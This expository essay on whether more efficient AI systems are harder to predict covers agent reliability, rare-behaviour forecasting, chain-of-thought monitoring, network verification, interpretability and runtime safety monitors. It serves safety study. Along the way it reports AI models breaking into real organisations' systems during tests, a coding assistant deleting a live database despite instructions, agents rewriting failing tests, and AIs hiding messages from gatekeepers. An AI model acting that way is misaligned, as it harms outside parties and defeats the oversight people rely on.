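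The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate test, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for a function's lowest point, and increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance.

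However, a model's answers don't necessarily vary more when variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, variance makes up 25% of its error. If a larger model has 0.05 of each, the share is 50%, even though its answers vary only half as much. The larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, so an observer who knew the correct answers could predict theirs more often. The sample questions in the prompt also changed from run to run in the science and general-knowledge tests, so those results reflect both chance and differences in the prompt.

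### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent that books flights or edits files takes many steps, and each step can go differently from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran five times on each of 191 tasks, with the temperature set to zero where the model supported it. Of the tasks, 165 came from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and working with files, and 26 came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

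If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another solves every task three times out of five. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second might fail at any task.

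Consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but overall reliability, which includes robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates as well as consistency, improved only slightly.

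A simpler explanation for part of this is that an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on this measure, and returns to 1 if it learns to solve the task every time. Greater capability can therefore reduce consistency before restoring it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

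In the customer-service test, the most capable models from each company broke rules least often, although their results were still inconsistent. Another language model checked whether agents had verified customers' identities, charged the right amounts and refused unauthorised changes. This is a statistical finding from 26 tasks and does not prove a bound on the models' behaviour. A single serious violation can also matter more than many small ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can be misleading.

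### Rewording a request

A model can give the same answer to the same request every time and still respond differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording separately by having a language model write five paraphrases of each task. Most of the leading models did almost as well with the new wording on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. The airline software in τ-bench offers few possible actions, so slightly different readings of a request usually lead to the same one. GAIA tasks use the open web, where a different reading can lead to a different search, which then affects every later step.

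The newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to wording, so this experiment doesn't show that capability makes the problem worse. Surprisingly, most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that returned an error, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail.

### Predicting success on a particular task

A user can't tell from an agent's average accuracy whether it has done a particular task correctly. One way to find out is to ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after each run and judged the answers on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

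An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. On this measure, the agent in the example could do no better than guessing.

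Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, only two Claude models reported confidence that was of much use for deciding which results to accept. Stronger models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at recognising which of their results are wrong. The agent also reports its confidence only after finishing, which is early enough for a user to reject a bad summary but too late to stop a mistaken refund.

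### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A developer may try a few thousand requests before release, while users send popular models billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how a model will behave over many more requests than were tested.

They start by measuring how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so on the first try. They then look at how this probability rises for the riskiest requests as the number of requests grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they find that for large *n*

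−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* · *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

where the constants *c* and *k* come from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behaviour with a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest of 1,000 with a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts another reduction of a third with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

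Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. They also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

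A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such an estimate can still help a developer decide whether to release a model. It can also reveal a risk that is tiny for any single request but large across many. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The method gives statistical predictability, not a bound, and it was checked only on deployments up to a few thousand times larger than the test.

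### From tests to use

These forecasts assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. An agent's surroundings can also differ from what its developers believe.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found these incidents later by reviewing records of the tests. Its more detailed assessment in September covered a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had given too little weight to signs that the systems were real. According to Infosecurity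 Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 records, had missed the fourth incident, and a wider search of 481 million found no others.

Four cases in 481 million records don't give a useful estimate of the risk, because in most of those records the model presumably had no opportunity to do the same thing. Rerunning the original tests with a working barrier wouldn't have shown how the models behaved without one either. The bound failed because the models were supposed to have no internet connection but did have one. A real disconnection would have kept them off the internet whatever they decided to do. The incidents show how a mistaken assumption about the environment can invalidate a prediction, but they don't show that the surprise was related to efficiency.

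Instructing an AI system not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than making it unable to do it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Removing its permission to delete data would have prevented the loss.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this text can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and final answers. For example, an agent may write that it plans to change a failing test instead of fixing the program, which gives a monitor time to stop it.

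Written reasoning takes computation to produce, because the model runs its whole network again for each token. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, leaving out the reasoning would cut the tokens it generates by about 99%. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to monitor, so developers can improve oversight by using more computation.

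Skipping the written steps is useful only if the model can still find the right answer. If future models can solve in a few tokens the problems that earlier ones had to work through in writing, a monitor will have less to read. According to OpenAI, researchers already worry that changes in training, or even continued scaling, could make models harder to monitor in this way.

The intuition behind the tradeoff claim is that removing intermediate results saves work but leaves an observer with less evidence. The closest match in present AI is a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could be as competent as one that writes out its reasoning and use less computation for each answer, but it would be harder to monitor. A model that can work this way won't necessarily do so, and developers can still require written reasoning, although this uses more tokens. Written reasoning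 may also omit something that affected the answer.

The effect of long reasoning on predictability also depends on what the observer can see. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, the runs with the most reasoning were the least consistent, so an observer who knew only the question would have had more trouble predicting their answers. Someone reading the reasoning as the model wrote it might still have been able to predict each run's answer.

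## Proving or estimating what a neural network will do

People who rely on test runs and written reasoning learn only about the cases they examine. But a neural network's weights determine its output for every input, so a proof about the weights could also cover untested cases.

Verifying a neural network means proving that for every input *x* in a set *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in a permitted region *Y*. For example, *X* might contain every version of a photograph in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker, and *Y* might contain all outputs that lead to the label "stop sign". Such a proof limits what the network can do on inputs in *X*, even if nobody understands how it recognises stop signs.

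### A network with two neurons

Most work on this problem concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network receives one number *x* between −1 and 2, and calculates

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 1 − *x*) and *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 3. The quickest method is to bound each neuron separately. Neither can output more than 2, so this only proves that *y* is at most 4. The bound is too high because the first neuron reaches 2 only when *x* is 2 and the second only when *x* is −1, so they never reach 2 together.

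The engineer can get an exact answer by considering which neurons are on, meaning that their output is positive:

- If both are on, *y* = *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1.
- If only the first is on, *y* = *x*, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is on, *y* = 1 − *x*, which is also at most 2.
- Both can't be off, because *x* would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

So *y* never exceeds 2. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu is a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases.

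Straight lines can replace many of these cases. For *z* between −1 and 2, max(0, *z*) is never above the line that rises from 0 at *z* = −1 to 2 at *z* = 2, so *h*<sub>1</sub> is at most 2(*x* + 1)/3 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 2(2 − *x*)/3. When the engineer adds these limits, *x* cancels out, leaving *y* ≤ 2 without any cases. In larger networks the lines are often too loose. The verifier then splits one uncertain neuron into "on" and "off", recalculates the lines, and keeps splitting only where the bound still fails.

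### Why the general problem is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input can make a ReLU network produce an output outside given bounds is NP-complete. Anyone can check such an input by running the network once, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

Verification is hard because a network can encode a 3-SAT problem. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", one neuron calculates max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable calculate max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. All these quantities can be 0 at once exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that proves they can't all be 0 also proves that the problem has no solution.

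Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the exponential time hypothesis have been unsupported since October 2026, but the NP-completeness proof never relied on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not improve on known results for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

### What verifiers can prove today

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on thousands of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. When Katz and colleagues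 first verified ACAS Xu, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties of this network, which concerned changes to a photograph ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

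A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two of the test networks were vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, built on the same basic design as language models. The winner proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The winner also gave one wrong answer. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that a separate checker can confirm, though Ladner and colleagues want to introduce this requirement.

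In one set of language tasks, small classifiers had to recognise sentences with a particular meaning, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, however they were worded. The developers had trained these classifiers to resist changes of wording, but 662 of the 1,080 properties were false. The proofs cover only the classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

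*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar for the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A smaller safety factor raised the share to 54%, but then some certificates were wrong.

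### Training networks to be provable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by including bounds on its output in its training. For each training picture, the software calculates bounds on how far the output could move if the picture changed slightly, and it penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. One network was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 in every value. It labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of test pictures would keep their correct labels under all such changes. For a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

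Ordinary networks have exceeded 95% accuracy on the same pictures for years, so the loss is about 12 percentage points for the smaller changes and 38 for the larger ones. This comparison is rough because the ordinary networks have different designs. Ordinary networks also usually fail when someone deliberately makes such changes, so part of the loss may come from making a network resist them, whether or not anyone proves that it does.

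A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove only 60.3% of its labels. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If all the properties it didn't finish checking are true, the wider network is more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%. More capable networks can therefore be harder to verify even if they behave at least as well.

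But a wasteful network can be harder to verify than an economical one with the same outputs, which is the opposite of the claimed tradeoff. A method called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. To see how this is possible, suppose we replace a connection that carries *x* with two neurons that calculate max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*). The result is still *x*, but the verifier must account for two more neurons that may be on or off.

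### More features than neurons

Using neurons efficiently can still make a network hard for people to interpret. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as "this text is in French". Trained networks seem to use superposition, which means that they represent more features than they have neurons. When they do, an observer cannot match each neuron to a single feature to see which features are active.

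For example, two neurons can represent three features by assigning them the pairs of values (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, their pairs add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by the feature's own pair, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with 0. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their pairs cancel out and every reading is 0.

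These errors are called interference, and they matter little if the features are rarely active together. But an observer who sees −0.5 in the first neuron can't tell from that neuron alone whether the second or the third feature is active.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) calculated how many neurons superposition can save. They studied networks that compute many new features from pairs of old ones, such as "red bird" from "red" and "bird". Computing *m* features takes at least about √(*m* log *m*) neurons, so *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. They also describe a network that needs only about √*m* · log *m* neurons. For a million features, that means between about 4,500 and 20,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, instead of the million needed with one neuron per feature.

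The lower bound comes from counting. A network design that can rearrange *m* features in any order needs different weights for each of the *m*! possible orders. For a million features, distinguishing these orders takes about 18.5 million bits. If the neurons are connected by *n*² one-bit weights, *n* must be at least about 4,300.

The savings depend on how many features are active at once. Adler and Shavit's basic design assumes a small, fixed number. If *v* features can be active together, the design needs about *v*2<sup>*v*</sup> log *m* times the resources. For *v* = 10, *v*2<sup>*v*</sup> alone is about 10,000.

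Adler and Shavit also proved that their network never makes a mistake on the inputs it is designed for. It is compact and in superposition, yet its behaviour is predictable because its designers know which combination of neurons represents each feature. Nobody has a complete list of these combinations for a large trained network. Researchers at Anthropic found about 12 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

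### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that are easier to understand by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and called the remaining part a circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

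The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more often than in ordinary models.

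Sparse models need much more computation for the same performance. Gao and colleagues call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing model size improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

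The more computationally efficient models in this experiment were harder to read, and the comparison is fair because the models had the same prediction error. Part of the readable models' inefficiency may come from today's chips, which are designed to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. A readable circuit helped the researchers predict one kind of failure, but it doesn't prove a bound on what the rest of the model will do.

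### When a simple model is enough

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain opaque ones. She held that there is often no tradeoff between accuracy and readability for tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous arrests.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules take almost no computation to apply, so the readable model is at least as efficient here. Her general explanation is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

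Finding that simple model can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible rule lists grows quickly with the number of columns. Rudin's evidence is also much weaker for photographs, sound and ordinary text, where a single pixel or letter means little. Networks that learn their own features do far better on such data than short rule lists, and nobody has written one that matches a large language model.

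### Estimating an average from the weights

A third approach, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop, is to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights. It requires neither a strict proof nor an explanation that people can read. The usual way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs, but this works badly for rare events. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an AI whose output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find one such output. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs, then multiply the three.

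ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes such estimates possible. Given this explanation, an estimator should be at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computation. The Complexity Gap Theorem does not rule this out, because it limits explanations simpler than the system they describe, and this explanation may be as complicated as the network.

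The estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose it initially estimates that a network outputs 0 on every input, and the network is then tested on 100 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs and outputs 1 each time. Random testing would give an estimated average of 1, but ARC's estimator should give 100/2<sup>*n*</sup> until there is a reason to think the other inputs also produce 1. ARC imposes this rule because training may have produced a network that behaves well only in tests.

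The two-neuron network shows how an average can be calculated from the weights alone. Suppose *x* now follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A standard formula gives an average of 0.40 for the first neuron and 1.08 for the second, so the average of *y* is 1.48. An estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deeper network, the values that reach later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks how they deviate from that shape.

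Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that estimating a network's expected output can be faster with their method than with random testing. They considered simple networks with *n* neurons in each layer, a fixed number of layers and random weights. To reach a small enough typical error *ε*, random testing takes about *n*²/*ε*² steps, while their method takes about *n*/*ε*². In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as random testing.

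The advantage was greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% when random testing would have needed about 100 times as much computation to expect one example. But the method often took longer than random testing in practice, because the researchers had not optimised the software for real hardware. Matching random testing in networks that are as deep as they are wide is still an open problem.

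### From random networks to trained ones

The method's main limitation is its reliance on random weights. Training can create complicated relationships between neurons, and the small set of deviations that the method tracks may miss them. ARC has made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but has not fully solved even that case.

Even tiny neural networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to 4o4-ai, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

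Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no fast algorithm can learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would not improve the estimate. Known scrambling methods make programs enormously slower, so this kind of opacity isn't a result of efficiency.

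ARC hopes to avoid the problem by observing the network throughout training and building up the explanation step by step. It expects, but has not shown, that this would take at most about as much computation as the training itself. If so, the explanation would at most roughly double the computation needed to produce a model, and this factor wouldn't grow with the model's ability.

Other researchers have turned to less ambitious goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained why his team now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable safety tasks with current models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on whether its model Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised that it was being tested.

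## What the tradeoff would mean for assurance

Nobody can yet calculate from a large model's weights how it will behave, so people who want to rely on one need another form of assurance. They can try to prove that the whole system is safe, add a simple controller that takes over before an accident, test the system many times, or use a less efficient system that is easier to predict. These strategies need different kinds of predictability, so a tradeoff between efficiency and predictability would harm some of them much more than others.

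### Proving that a whole system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with a guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing to meet it.

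For example, a small neural network might control the heater in a tank of chemicals that must never exceed 50°C. Once a minute, it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The verifier proves that the network never turns the heater on above 47°C. According to the world model, a minute of heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees, and the tank never warms up with the heater off. The tank therefore can't pass 50°C if it starts below that, even if nobody can predict when the network will turn the heater on.

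This guarantee reduces performance slightly. If a minute of heating never actually adds more than 2 degrees, the network could safely heat the tank at up to 48°C, but this can't be proved because the model allows for a larger rise. The loss can be much larger when the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may face "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". They suggest that the model should instead list everything a person might do, and that the verifier should prove safety in every case. But if the list for a city street includes stepping off the kerb at any moment, a car can meet the specification only by driving very slowly.

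The guarantee also weakens over time if the model might be wrong. If the probability of an error in the model is at most *ε* per step, the guarantee holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one-minute steps and an *ε* of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% for a day and 59% for a year.

Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no machine in the physical world has a proof of this kind. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only errors in the code. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

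He also argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. He writes that to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone, we would have to simulate the virus and the person's whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

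Much of this objection concerns exact prediction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the co-author accepts that it is too hard for current methods.

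Narrower guarantees are more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the machine compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences, engineers only need to prove that it never makes anything on the list, which doesn't require a model of the human body. But the list may omit a dangerous sequence, so Dickson's objection still applies to the broader claim that the machine will never make anything harmful.

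Dickson also asks how buyers could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. They would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, which someone using a chatbot over the internet can't do. The reply suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, but buyers would then have to trust that hardware. It accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

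Sometimes a bound isn't enough, because an AI might hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery plans all meet the specification, the choice of plan can carry 10 bits of information. The reply suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one allowed. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit. This protection needs exact predictability, and finding the one permitted plan may take more computation than finding any acceptable plan.

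### What became of the programme

Dalrymple launched a £59 million programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications to concentrate on cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May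 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

These changes leave the proposal's most ambitious claims largely untested. They don't show that Dickson was right, because ARIA didn't cite the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for them. AI has made proofs about software much easier to write, as Dickson expected. He thought modelling the world outside the computer would be the harder problem, and proofs about code don't address it.

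A tradeoff limited to exact predictability would do little harm to this strategy, because most of its proofs need only a bound. If bounds also became harder to prove as systems became more efficient, developers would have to give up either the proof or some performance. So far, the loss has ranged from about 10% of speed for the seL4 kernel to as much as 38 percentage points of accuracy for provably robust image classifiers.

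### Taking over before an accident

Engineers don't have to prove anything about a complex controller if a simple one can always take over in time to keep the system safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms into a system with the safety of one and the features of the other.

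Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the right items. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort, a slow but proven program, sorts the list again. The final answer is always correct, but only the slow program's speed is guaranteed. For a million items, that can mean about 500 billion comparisons instead of 20 million.

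A car can't undo a collision, so its monitor has to act in advance. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as

*u*<sub>act</sub>(*x*) = *u*<sub>des</sub>(*x*) if *φ*(*x*) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub>, and *u*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) otherwise.

Here *x* is the current state, *u*<sub>des</sub> is the complex controller's command, *u*<sub>b</sub> is the backup controller's command, and *u*<sub>act</sub> is the command the system carries out. The monitor uses *φ*(*x*) to predict the state one step later if the system follows the complex controller. *C*<sub>S</sub> is the set of safe states, which must exclude any state from which the backup controller could no longer prevent an accident.

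Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes take half a second to respond, then reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops within

*v*/2 + *v*²/12

metres, which is 43.3 metres at its current speed. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It measures the car's speed and its distance from the lorry.
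2. It calculates the worst that could happen before the next check. If the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second.
3. It calculates the stopping distance from that speed, which is 44.5 metres.
4. It adds the two distances. If the lorry is at least 46.5 metres away, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise the simple controller brakes.

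When the lorry is 50 metres away, the complex controller can issue any command for the next tenth of a second, and the car will still be able to stop. When it is 46 metres away, the simple controller must take over at once. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the car never hits the lorry, provided the measurements and the figures for the brakes are right. Engineers need to know only how much difference the complex controller's next command could make in a tenth of a second, so they don't have to predict the command itself.

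If the monitor can read the complex controller's command, the simple controller can take over slightly later. If the complex controller is holding the speed steady, the simple one doesn't have to take over until the lorry is 45.3 metres away.

The main loss of performance comes from caution about conditions the monitor can't detect. The brakes might slow the car only half as quickly on a wet road as on a dry one. If the driver can see 50 metres ahead, the car can travel at about 78 km/h on a dry road and still stop within that distance, but at only about 57 km/h on a wet one. A monitor that can't detect whether the road is wet must enforce the lower limit all the time.

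More computation can reduce this loss. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that designers have to balance how much a monitor computes while the system runs against how cautious the monitor is. They can calculate simple switching conditions in advance, store an approximate set of safe states, or have the system prove during operation that it can still recover. A monitor with little time to compute needs wider safety margins, so saving computation can reduce performance for a given guarantee.

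### When there is no safe fallback

A car on an empty road can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A trading program that halts may leave its owner with investments that are losing value. Even a sensible fallback can be wrong in unusual circumstances. In October 2023 a collision threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco, and she ended up underneath it. The taxi braked hard, then started to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

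The monitor also has to detect danger in time. In the hybrid designs that Floridi recommends, a verified controller applies the brakes while a neural network interprets the camera images. If the network doesn't detect a lorry until it is 30 metres away, the car will hit it, even though every proof about the braking controller is correct. For an AI that writes emails, refusing to send a message is an easy fallback, but a simple monitor may be unable to identify harmful messages.

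The same approach can protect a program that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a "shield" automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield blocks actions that could break the rule. If a robot must never run out of power, for example, the shield allows a move only if the robot will have enough charge left to reach its charger. If each move uses one unit of charge, a robot with 11 units that is 10 squares from the charger can move closer but not further away.

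In all of that paper's experiments, the shielded programs did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned better. This goes against the claimed tradeoff. However, designers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, which is much easier to write for a robot's battery than for a conversation.

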